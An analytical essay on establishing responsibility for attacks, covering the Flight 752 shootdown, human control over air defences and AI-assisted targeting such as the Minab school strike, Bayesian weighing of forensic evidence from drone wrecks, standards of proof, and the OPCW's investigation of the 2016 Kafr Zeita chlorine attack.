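Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its own missiles had hit the airliner.

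Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew of a mobile missile launcher had failed to realign it after moving it, leaving it more than 100 degrees off. The airliner therefore seemed to be coming from a direction where no departing flight should have been. The operator tried to reach the command centre, got no answer and fired without the permission he needed.

This account may well be true, but outsiders could not test its most important parts. Specialists in Paris read the airliner's flight recorders, which documented the flight until shortly after the first missile exploded but could not show what the operator saw on his screen or whether he had called his superiors. Iran had the evidence of that, because it held the launcher, its crew and the communications records. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but criticised Iran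 for leaving much of it unexplained. An Ontario judge, in a case that Iran did not defend, concluded that the attack was probably intentional. The dispute was over what the person who launched the missiles knew, not whether a person had launched them.

### Nominal and real control

A person has nominal control if the weapon will not fire without their approval. Real control also requires that they can make their own judgement. Bode and Watts name three conditions for this. The operator must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The operator should also be able to abort the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they met the other three conditions poorly.

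Bode and Watts base their argument on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems. As these systems took over more tasks, operators went from controlling them to watching them. Operators stepped in only when something went wrong, and then had to act very quickly with little practice. Bode and Watts conclude that this change unintentionally left operators likely to fail, and that better training cannot fully solve the problem.

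Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, or to overlook whatever the computer fails to flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students who monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it, even though both groups had the same working instruments.

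Automation bias may explain the Tornado shootdown, but it explains Iran Air 655 poorly. Aegis had measured the airliner's climb correctly, and the Vincennes crew would have done better to rely on its figures. An investigator therefore can't assume that people used sound judgement whenever they departed from the machine's output, or that they trusted software too much whenever an attack was mistaken. People also misidentify targets when no computer is involved. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one of its examples, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

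Automation bias is hard to detect in the record of a single strike, because a reviewer who agrees blindly enters the same keystroke as one who agrees after careful checking. The reviewer's other decisions may help. Suppose a log shows that a reviewer approved all 200 targets that the software proposed during a shift, after an average of 20 seconds each. The reviewer may have stopped checking, or the software may have been right every time. A record of which images the reviewer opened would help investigators judge which happened. They could then repeat the shift with other trained reviewers, add 20 proposals known to be wrong, and count how many the reviewers caught.

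### When software proposes the target

In the invented drone log from an earlier section, a lock command from the ground was good evidence that a person had selected the truck. Suppose instead that a ground station had detected 400 vehicles in pictures from a reconnaissance drone, ranked them, and shown an operator the top one with a button marked "approve". The attack drone's log would contain the same lock command, but software would have made most of the choice before the operator pressed the button.

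To judge how much the operator contributed, an investigator would need the ground station's records of the other candidates, the reasons it displayed for its ranking, and the operator's past rejections. An operator who could see only the top-ranked truck could veto the attack but could not choose another vehicle. CNA argued in 2018 that the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons should also consider software that helps identify targets but leaves the final decision to a person.

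In the best-documented recent case of this kind, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Senior officials acknowledged that the US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In March, House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

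The UN mission investigating the strike interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article on a campaigning website that quotes the mission's report. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base, including direct hits on the centre of the school. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the compound next door.

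A Tomahawk normally flies to coordinates that its users set before launch, so this finding nearly settles the mode of control. It does not explain why the school's coordinates were on a target list. No crater or missile fragment could show whether an analyst or Maven had proposed the school, or what the people who approved the strike had seen.

The Pentagon has the records that could settle whether a human was in control. It gave its inquiry into the Iran school strike to a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late October the Pentagon had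 not announced a release date.

Until it publishes them, outsiders depend on leaks, which point to old information:

- Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site. The note was missed because military computer systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Sources told CNN that the target-development platform had carried alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
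- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

These accounts partly conflict. If the platform warned its users that the intelligence was old, they had a reason to doubt it. In that case the failure was not simple automation bias, because the officials disregarded the computer's warning. But the people who dismissed the alerts may not have been those who approved the strike, and the leaks do not make clear who saw what.

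It is also uncertain how much time anyone had to review each target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, and they may have begun weeks earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

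David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his own assessment, and a human could have made the final decision in every version of events above. According to *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), the preliminary inquiry had pointed in March to an outdated label on the target, and investigators were still examining whether human analysis, an AI-assisted system or both had gone wrong. The published evidence does not show which of these happened.

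### Is a recorded human decision enough?

Some would reply that the inquiry can stop at the person who approved the strike. Armies give commanders authority so that somebody is answerable, and if officers could blame persuasive software, they could excuse almost anything. Governments in the Geneva talks have adopted a similar principle, that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to an article on the law website Just Security.

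Iran Air 655 is a fair test of this view, because everyone knew who had made the decision. That was enough to show that the United States had shot down the airliner, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. Knowing who made the decision did not settle whether Rogers was at fault. Fogarty concluded that he had acted reasonably on the information he had, and recommended no action against him. Disputing that conclusion means arguing about what his crew told him, what the displays showed and how much time he had, none of which is in the record of who fired the missiles.

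The objection is therefore right about who has to answer for a strike, but not about how to judge the answer. Just Security says investigators must establish what a weapon's users knew or had reason to know, and expects AI to make this harder. It also warns that looking for one culprit can hide failures of training, testing or data for which no single person is responsible. If the leaks about Minab are accurate, punishing whoever approved the strike would not fix the outdated target database.

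In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep tamper-proof records of each engagement so that inspectors could later check whether a human had been in control. These records would be much more useful if they also included the operator's screen and voice. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's recordings showed exactly where the airliner was but not why the crew thought it was diving.

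## How should the clues be combined, and how certain can a finding be?

After most strikes, investigators receive no tamper-proof records. They may have only the point of impact, a file from the weapon's computer and a wreck with no receiver, and more than one kind of attack could leave any of these. To weigh a clue, investigators estimate how probable it would be under each rival hypothesis. These probabilities are called the clue's likelihoods. A clue that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't help to choose between them, however suspicious it looks.

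The investigator also needs a prior for each hypothesis, which is its probability before anyone has looked at the wreck. Using Bayes' rule, the investigator multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the clue under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100%. These results become the priors for the next clue.

### An example with invented numbers

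Suppose a small attack drone hits the ground beside a truck at a road junction, and its warhead only partly explodes. All the numbers in this example are invented. In this part of the front, remote pilots select the target in 60% of strikes by such drones, the drone flies to preset coordinates in 30%, and software selects the target in 10%.

Examiners find no command receiver and no cable spool. A piloted drone must have had one or the other, so they would miss it only if the blast had destroyed it or thrown it clear, which happens in 2% of cases. Drones guided by preset coordinates or software don't need a receiver, but one in ten carries one anyway, so the likelihood of finding neither part is 0.9 for both types. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012 for a pilot, 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for preset coordinates and 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for software. Dividing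 each product by their sum, 0.372, gives probabilities of 3% for a pilot, 73% for preset coordinates and 24% for software.

The examiners then find a truck-recognition model on the drone's disk. Half of piloted drones carry one, to highlight vehicles on the pilot's screen, but only a tenth of drones that fly to preset coordinates do. Finally, the examiners measure the distance from the point of impact to the truck. Pilots and software both aim at trucks and sometimes miss. A drone flying to preset coordinates may also land near a truck, because trucks often stop at this junction.

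| | Remote pilot | Preset coordinates | Software selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood of finding no receiver | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Probability after this clue* | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Likelihood of finding the recognition model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| *Probability after this clue* | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| Likelihood of an impact close to a truck | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *Probability after this clue* | 6% | 13% | 81% |

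The missing receiver almost rules out a pilot, but it doesn't help distinguish software selection from preset coordinates, which remain three times as probable. Large numbers of drones are a similar clue. Kallenborn argues that people could hardly control hundreds of drones individually at the same time, but drones on preset routes don't need anyone to control them either. In this example, most of the evidence for software selection over preset coordinates comes from the recognition model.

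Now suppose examiners find an identical wreck in a war where software selection is still rare. The priors are 43% for a pilot, 55% for preset coordinates and 2% for software. With the same clues and likelihoods, the final probabilities are 9%, 54% and 37%, so preset coordinates are now the best explanation.

In both wars, the three clues together are 19 times as probable when software selected the target as when the drone flew to preset coordinates. But before the clues are considered, the odds of software selection against preset coordinates are one to three in the first war and about one to 27 in the second. To work out from the wreck how probable software selection is, an investigator therefore has to estimate how common autonomous attacks already are. The first few autonomous attacks in any war will be the hardest to establish, because there are hardly any earlier cases on which to base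 that estimate.

### Clues from the same drone

Clues from one drone are often connected, so examiners should not take each likelihood from a general list and multiply them all together. Suppose they also report that the drone contained a Jetson computer. Taken alone, this finding might have likelihoods of 0.5 for a pilot, 0.2 for preset coordinates and 0.95 for software. Multiplying these in would raise the probability of software selection in the first war from 81% to 93%. But the examiners have already counted the recognition model, which needed a computer to run on. Once they know about the model, a suitable computer is almost certain under every hypothesis, so finding one should barely change the probability.

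Examiners must therefore condition each likelihood on the hypothesis and on all the clues already counted. For the Jetson, they should estimate how often they would find one in, say, a piloted drone with no receiver in its wreck but a recognition model on its disk.

The 0.5 in the table may fail this test. If a pilot was steering a drone whose wreck contains no receiver, something destroyed or removed the receiver, and a fire that did so would often have ruined the disk too. Finding a readable model on the disk should then be less likely than it is for piloted drones in general. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the final probability of a pilot from 6% to about 2%.

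The point of impact must be interpreted with the same care. At a petrol station, even a drone flying to preset coordinates may well land near a propane tank. If such an impact is equally probable under every hypothesis, it does not change their relative probabilities.

With more than a few clues, these connections are hard to track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how to handle evidence with many components using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each fact to whatever it affects. Here, "fire" would have arrows to both "receiver missing" and "disk readable", which would show that the two clues are not independent.

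### Guidance from forensic science, and its critics

Forensic laboratories have worked on this problem for years with fibres, glass and footprints. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a common approach for nearly sixty European laboratories, based on rival hypotheses and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio, such as the 19 in the example, is the probability of the findings under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Examiners can use it to state how strong their findings are without estimating how common autonomous attacks are.

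The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, adds several precautions that would suit drone investigations. Experts should list the possible findings and assign their probabilities before they start the examination. An examiner who wrote down 0.1 before opening the disk can't lower it afterwards to make the evidence look stronger. If the ratio would be close to one whatever they found, they should tell whoever commissioned the work that the examination may not answer the question.

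The guidance also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the findings given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the findings. In the war in which software selection was rare, for example, the findings were 19 times as probable under software selection as under preset coordinates, but preset coordinates remained the more probable explanation.

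Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, object in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that the ratio is less neutral than it looks, because a ratio against several alternatives depends on how probable each alternative was to begin with. If the examiner compares software selection with "anything else", the same clues are about 39 times as probable under software selection in the first war and 29 times in the second. The difference comes entirely from the prior probabilities for pilots and preset coordinates.

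A hypothesis that the examiner leaves out effectively has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. The example left out the possibility that somebody loaded a picture of this particular truck onto the drone before launch. Suppose this possibility accounts for 5 of the 30 percentage points given to preset coordinates, and the three clues have likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 under it. The probability of software selection then falls from 81% to 68%, and there is an 18% chance that a person picked this particular truck.

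Lund and Iyer want experts to report how much the likelihood ratio varies across all reasonable assumptions, because the people making the decision may not share the expert's assumptions. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) accuses them of misunderstanding the method, but agrees that nobody should adopt an expert's ratio without further thought. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* goes further than Lund and Iyer by rejecting ratios based on personal judgement. It argues that experts should estimate ratios from data and report how precise the estimates are.

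For drones, this is the most damaging objection, because hardly any data exist. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) supports likelihood ratios but cites an experiment in which handwriting examiners estimated how often certain features occur and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, the 0.1 in the example could really be 0.3, for example if a workshop had copied the same disk onto all its drones. This change alone would lower the final probability of software selection from 81% to 65%.

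Publishing the numbers does not protect against such errors either. Rootclaim, an organisation that calculates probabilities for disputed events, analysed the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. According to its *Track Record*, it put the probability that opposition forces were responsible at 52%, then at 96%, and then at 83%. Rootclaim acknowledges that virtually all the Western intelligence agencies, human rights organisations and research institutes that studied the attack blamed the Syrian government. Explicit numbers do let critics see which one they disagree with.

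The Forensic Science Regulator lets experts report a precise ratio only if they have enough good data. With limited data, they should give an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times". If they have only their own experience, they should express the ratio in words and disclose that it rests on experience alone. Drone examiners would mostly have to use words until somebody builds a collection of drones whose mode of control is known. Test flights could supply one, since the testers would know who or what had selected each target.

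Words also cause problems because different scales define the same phrase differently. "Much more probable" stands for a ratio of 100 to 1,000 on the Regulator's scale, but 1,000 to 10,000 on a European scale that Morrison and colleagues reproduce. They reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand such statements and could not determine which format works best.

### Three standards of proof

A commission or court also has to decide how certain it must be before it states a finding. Most commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions have used "reasonable grounds to believe" or "reasonable suspicion", according to United Nations guidance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026) says its investigators do the same. The UN inquiry into North Korea took reasonable grounds to mean a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give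 an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that an incident had occurred.

A few UN missions have used the balance of probabilities, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. This is also the usual standard in English and American civil cases. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* describes as near-certainty. Commissions of inquiry don't use this standard because they don't establish guilt as courts do.

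These standards can't be reliably translated into percentages such as 40%, 51% and 95%. The definition from the North Korea inquiry does not specify how probable the incident has to be. Investigators also don't always use the names consistently. The UN mission that examined Israel's 2010 attack on a flotilla bound for Gaza adopted the balance of probabilities, according to the UN guidance, but decided matters so that its members "felt sure of their conclusions", which sounds much stricter than 51%.

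Even the balance of probabilities is ambiguous when there are three hypotheses. Suppose the probability of software selection is 45%, of preset coordinates 30% and of a pilot 25%. Software selection is the most likely explanation, but it is still more likely false than true. The study of the International Court of Justice defines the equivalent standard as one party's evidence having greater probative value than the other's. A state arguing for software selection might therefore win against one that argued only for a pilot, but lose if it had to show that its account was probably true.

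Legal scholars and philosophers have debated a deeper objection since the 1970s. Suppose captured records show that 95 of the 100 drones launched at a town one night were in autonomous mode, but nobody knows which five were not. Before anyone has examined a fragment, the probability that software selected any given drone's target might be close to 95%. Many philosophers of law would still refuse to treat this as proof about a particular strike, because none of the evidence concerns that strike specifically. For the same reason, a commission should be reluctant to base a finding mainly on its prior.

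Two findings can each meet a standard of proof even if their combination does not. If there is an 81% chance that software selected the truck and, given that it did, an 80% chance that nobody could have stopped the attack, the chance that both are true is about 65%. A commission should therefore assess the whole claim that a drone attacked "without any human control", rather than only its parts.

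### The cost of each error

How certain a finding must be depends on what happens if it is wrong. A false finding of autonomy may excuse an operator who deliberately chose a civilian target. It may also lead the other side to adopt autonomous targeting. For example, a report that Russian software was choosing targets would strengthen those who want Ukraine to relax its own rules against the practice. Such a finding is also hard to take back, as later accounts of the Kargu-2 illustrate.

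If investigators miss a case where the weapon selected the target itself, a state may break a limit on autonomous weapons without anyone noticing. Kallenborn hopes that examining weapons after use will lead to sanctions and so deter violations, but this works only if states expect investigators to catch them. A missed case may also lead prosecutors to accuse a pilot who never saw the target.

Suppose that a false finding of software selection is *k* times as harmful as a missed one, and that the probability of software selection is *p*. The expected harm is *k*(1 − *p*) from reporting software selection and *p* from not reporting it, so reporting does less harm on average if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the errors are equally bad, 80% if a false finding is four times as bad, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. The 81% in the first war is just above the 80% threshold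 but below the 90% one.

Nobody can measure *k*, but the formula shows why different actions in the same case can need different thresholds. Asking the army for its ground station records does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so even the 37% in the second war would justify it. Imposing sanctions or publicly accusing a state of breaking a ban would require a much higher figure. An investigator can also report that the mode of control remains unresolved, which avoids a false finding but may miss a violation.

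### How to word the finding

The Forensic Science Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but says "None of the material was present" may not be one. Examiners should likewise write that they found no receiver, not that the drone had none. The regulator also advises against using "consistent with" when an expert has considered only one hypothesis. A Jetson, for instance, is consistent with both terminal guidance and target selection by software.

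An examiner who reports on the wreck in the example could write:

> "In our opinion, which is based on experience, not statistical data, these findings are more probable if the drone's software selected the truck than if the drone was flying to coordinates set before launch. This does not mean that software selection is the more probable explanation."

"More probable" is the Regulator's term for a ratio between ten and one hundred. The last clause is there to prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. The sentence names the alternative so that readers can ask about others, such as a stored picture of the truck.

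A commission has to go further and state what it believes. If it doesn't know whether software selection is common or rare in this war, it could write:

> "There are reasonable grounds to believe that no pilot was steering the drone that struck the road junction on 12 May, but the evidence does not establish whether its software selected the truck or the drone flew to preset coordinates."

This wording limits the finding to one drone and one date. It also separates the well-supported conclusion about the pilot from the open question about the software, so a journalist who quotes only the first half will still report something true. The commission should publish its estimate of how common autonomous attacks were, because a reader with a different estimate could reach a different conclusion from the same wreck.

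## How does the OPCW establish who used a chemical weapon?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning these weapons, has published findings on who carried out chemical attacks in Syria since 2020. Syria joined in 2013 under Russian and American pressure and to avert Western air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It agreed to hand over its stockpile, but reports of chemical attacks continued. The OPCW then had to investigate them during a war, in a country whose government was the main suspect.

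### Three bodies with different mandates

In 2014 the OPCW set up the Fact-Finding Mission, which determines whether somebody used a chemical weapon in an incident. It does not identify who was responsible, as The Jerusalem Post notes. To identify those responsible, the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. The mechanism attributed three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to the Syrian government, and in October 2017 it blamed the government for the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun. Russia, the government's ally, vetoed several attempts to renew the mechanism's mandate, which expired that November.

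The OPCW's member states then acted without the Council. On 27 June 2018 their Conference, in which no state has a veto, voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the Joint Investigative Mechanism reached no conclusion.

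The team's first report, which Al-Bab (2020) quotes, covered three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. For one of them, the team identified the type of aircraft, its brigade, the airbase it had left and the model of the sarin bomb. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the team has issued five reports and blamed the forces of former president Bashar al-Assad for six attacks. It blamed Islamic State for a seventh, a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea in 2015.

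### The cylinder from Kafr Zeita

The OPCW published the fifth and latest report in January 2026. It concerns Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama that opposition groups held in 2016. On the evening of 1 October that year, a yellow gas cylinder hit the ground above caves that an armed group was using, about 300 metres from an underground hospital. The team identified 62 people with symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure. At least 35 of them received hospital treatment, and nobody died.

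The team opened the case in March 2024, more than seven years after the attack. It reviewed over 15,600 files, 53 witness statements, and data on 13 samples. The Fact-Finding Mission had taken more than half of the statements. The team also hired nine outside experts and specialists.

The investigators never reached the site, so they relied heavily on the cylinder. The Fact-Finding Mission had received it on 12 April 2017, and the OPCW has held it ever since. For the six months before that, the team used photographs and videos from the morning after the attack, which it authenticated by checking their location and metadata. A munitions specialist compared them with the stored cylinder and concluded that it was the same one. The early pictures already show the broken valve and corroded top, but the match does not rule out tampering in between.

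Photographs show the 1.37-metre cylinder without the protective cap that such cylinders normally have screwed over the valve. The thread that would have held the cap was undamaged, so somebody had probably removed it before the impact, which would have made it easier for the gas to escape. Photographs also show a fin and bent steel straps near the point of impact. The specialist identified them as parts of a cradle that would have made the cylinder fall nose first, making it more likely to rupture.

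According to the stamps on the cylinder, a Chinese company made it in 2001 to hold chlorine. The UN panel on Libya would probably have asked China to trace the serial number. The OPCW instead issued a correction in March 2026, saying that such cylinders have many uses and that the team listed the markings only to describe the cylinder, not to indicate its origin or contents. This is hard to reconcile with a passage in the original report that cites the markings as evidence of chlorine. But the finding does not depend on the markings, because the team had tested the metal and the paint.

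### Chlorine, bleach or acid?

In October 2024 the team took 12 new samples from the cylinder: six of rust, four of paint and two from the brass remains of the valve. Rust from the inside contained a lot of chloride, which shows that the cylinder had held chlorine, as any commercial chlorine cylinder would have. On the outside, rust on the neck contained 1.4 to 1.9 milligrams of chloride per gram, about seven times as much as rust on the body. Ordinary rust in the countryside, far from the sea, contains almost none. The team concluded that chlorine had streamed out of the top.

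The pattern is not perfectly regular, because rust on the ring at the base contained more chloride than rust on the body. The team attributes this to the cylinder tumbling down a slope while it was leaking, which is plausible, but the same explanation would fit many other patterns.

The team commissioned research into how chlorine affects this type of paint. The researchers found that chlorine produces a particular chlorinated fatty acid, and the paint at the cylinder's neck contained 21 times as much of it as the paint on the body. But bleach can produce the same acid, so somebody could in principle have faked this evidence by pouring bleach over the top of the cylinder.

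The valve helps to rule out bleach. It was made of yellow brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. Chlorine gas draws the zinc out of the surface and leaves a red-brown layer of copper. The broken valve was red-brown in photographs from about 15 hours after the attack, and a forensic laboratory later found that its surface was about 95% copper, compared with 62% inside the metal. When the laboratory tested pieces of yellow brass, chlorine gas turned the brass red-brown within 30 minutes, bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid had browned it only slightly after a day.

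This is the most useful of the chemical tests because its result would be unlikely if somebody had used bleach. The team concluded that only chlorine gas could explain the colour, but that goes slightly too far because the experiment tested only three substances.

### Could somebody have staged the attack?

Assad's government denied using chemical weapons anywhere, so the team examined whether its opponents could have faked the attack to discredit it. In one scenario, the opponents placed an empty commercial cylinder at the site and filmed people pretending to be ill. They would have had to dent and rupture the cylinder convincingly, although the Fact-Finding Mission had found no traces of explosives on it. They would also have needed skilled chemists to reproduce the markers in the rust, paint and brass at the right concentrations and locations.

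In another scenario, they brought a cylinder from an earlier chlorine attack. The colour of the valve is evidence against this. After an attack on the town of Saraqib in 2018, the brass valve of a similar cylinder was red-brown in a photograph taken within 12 hours, but pale corrosion covered it 14 days later. The Kafr Zeita cylinder must therefore have released its gas recently, and the team knew of no other recent attack nearby that could have supplied it. With only one cylinder for comparison, the date of the release is uncertain by several days, but that is precise enough to test this scenario.

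Chemical analysis cannot rule out a simpler deception, in which somebody broke open a full chlorine cylinder on the spot, because that would have left much the same chemical markers. The dents are evidence against this. A ballistics expert simulated impacts on rocky ground and found that the damage required a speed of about 120 metres per second, at an angle close to perpendicular. There were no tall buildings nearby, and the sides of the valley are only 20 to 30 metres high. An object that falls 30 metres reaches about 24 metres per second. The cylinder also had no rocket motor and was too big for any known artillery piece, so it must have fallen from an aircraft, and the opposition groups had no crewed aircraft.

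The munition's design is further evidence against staging. Forgers would probably have copied something the Syrian military was known to use, but nobody had documented a cylinder in a cradle with three fins before. Syrian forces used essentially the same design in later attacks. The design became evidence against staging only after those attacks, and an investigator in 2016 might have found it suspicious because it was unfamiliar.

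The witness evidence is less consistent. At least 13 witnesses described a smell like that of chlorine-based cleaning products. Two toxicologists, who received 28 accounts anonymised to reduce bias, judged the symptoms consistent with an irritant gas such as chlorine. But at least 14 witnesses described a dark yellow cloud "illuminated by the setting sun", while the team put sunset at 18:16 and the attack between 19:00 and 19:40. The team did not explain the discrepancy. Some witnesses may have misremembered the light after so many years. The time of the attack is better supported, because the first alert on social media appeared at 19:17.

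### From the cylinder to the helicopter

Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops to find which would produce the right impact. Three possibilities remained: a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane at 150 metres or lower. The aeroplane would have had to approach from the north-west, which did not match the flight paths witnesses described, and 20 witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The cradle's straps were also too weak to hold the cylinder reliably under a wing. The team concluded that a crew had pushed the cylinder out of the cargo bay by hand, and that only the Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport helicopter, fitted the evidence.

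A person had evidently released the weapon, so the team could concentrate on whose crew it was. The team listed 13 airbases within range. Opposition forces held six of them, and Aleppo's airport was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at only four of the other six. The team relied on former pilots, military experts and witnesses to choose Hama from these four. The witnesses included at least five spotters, who watched for aircraft and listened to pilots' radios to warn of raids, but the spotter network around Hama was new and not yet fully operational.

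Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria and shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team attributed the helicopter to the Syrian air force partly because it had no information pointing to another operator. Although this argument relies on missing information, it is reasonable because investigators had already linked Syrian helicopters to several similar attacks. A recording of the pilot talking to flight control at Hama would have been much better evidence, but the team could not authenticate the purported recording it received.

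The helicopters at Hama formally belonged to the 63rd Helicopter Brigade, but according to documents and at least one witness, the air force had assigned several to the Tiger Forces, an elite unit leading the fighting north of the city. The team also obtained information that the General Command had given field commanders the authority to use chlorine. It could not trace a specific order for this attack.

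The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama, under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita. It made no finding about whether the crew was aiming at the caves, the hospital or the valley in general.

### What Syria's cooperation added

In June 2024 the team invited Assad's government to provide information about the attack and received no answer. Assad fled Syria on 8 December. Two months later, a member of the team entered the country for the first time, and the new president promised full access. During a visit in September 2025, officials gave the team documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

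Unlike a cylinder, documents can show which unit controlled a helicopter or who had the authority to approve the use of chlorine. The papers from the new government included flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, but these did not show an Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that the air force's secrecy practices could explain the omission. If crews never logged chemical missions, the records neither support nor weaken the finding.

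Security and logistical problems also kept the team out of Kafr Zeita until the investigation was over. The team judged that it would have found little at the site, because nine years had passed and later fighting had badly damaged the area.

The new government has since given the OPCW much more, including about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency's report *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced that a search of undeclared sites had found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (Space War, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). SNHR argues that the bombs and a chemical found with them help connect the state's weapons programme to particular attacks. A matching bomb in a government store would be good evidence of where a munition came from, but investigators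 would still need orders or testimony to learn who decided to use it. The team has not yet published a report based on these finds.

OPCW staff also had to interrupt their work and leave Syria on 17 March 2026 for security reasons, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a completely accurate declaration of the old arsenal will ever be possible.

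### What the team cannot decide

The team describes its task as establishing facts. It cannot force anyone to provide documents or testimony. It may identify the people involved in an attack, but it has no authority to find them criminally responsible. The commanders' names are blacked out in the public version of the Kafr Zeita report, although all member states can read the confidential passages. The team cannot make a final ruling that Syria broke the Convention. That decision is up to the OPCW's member states.

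Courts may later need the evidence, so the team passes it to a UN body that prepares case files on crimes in Syria for prosecutors. This is one reason the team handles samples so strictly. Each sample travels under a numbered, tamper-proof seal to two laboratories, with control samples whose contents the OPCW already knows. If a laboratory gets a control sample wrong, the OPCW knows not to trust its other results.

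### Objections from Syria and Russia

Russia and Assad's government argued that the team was illegitimate because the Convention does not empower the OPCW to assign blame, and only the Security Council could give it that power. The states that voted for the team replied that the Convention makes the Conference responsible for overseeing compliance. This seems the better reading, since it is hard to oversee a ban on using a weapon without asking who used it. Under Russia's reading, Russia could also have vetoed any investigation of its ally.

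After the 2021 report on Saraqib, Syria's foreign ministry called the charge "fabricated" and the team "so-called", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Syria and Russia also complained that the investigators worked remotely and relied on material from the opposition. That was a real weakness, but Syria was largely responsible for it because it had refused to let the team in.

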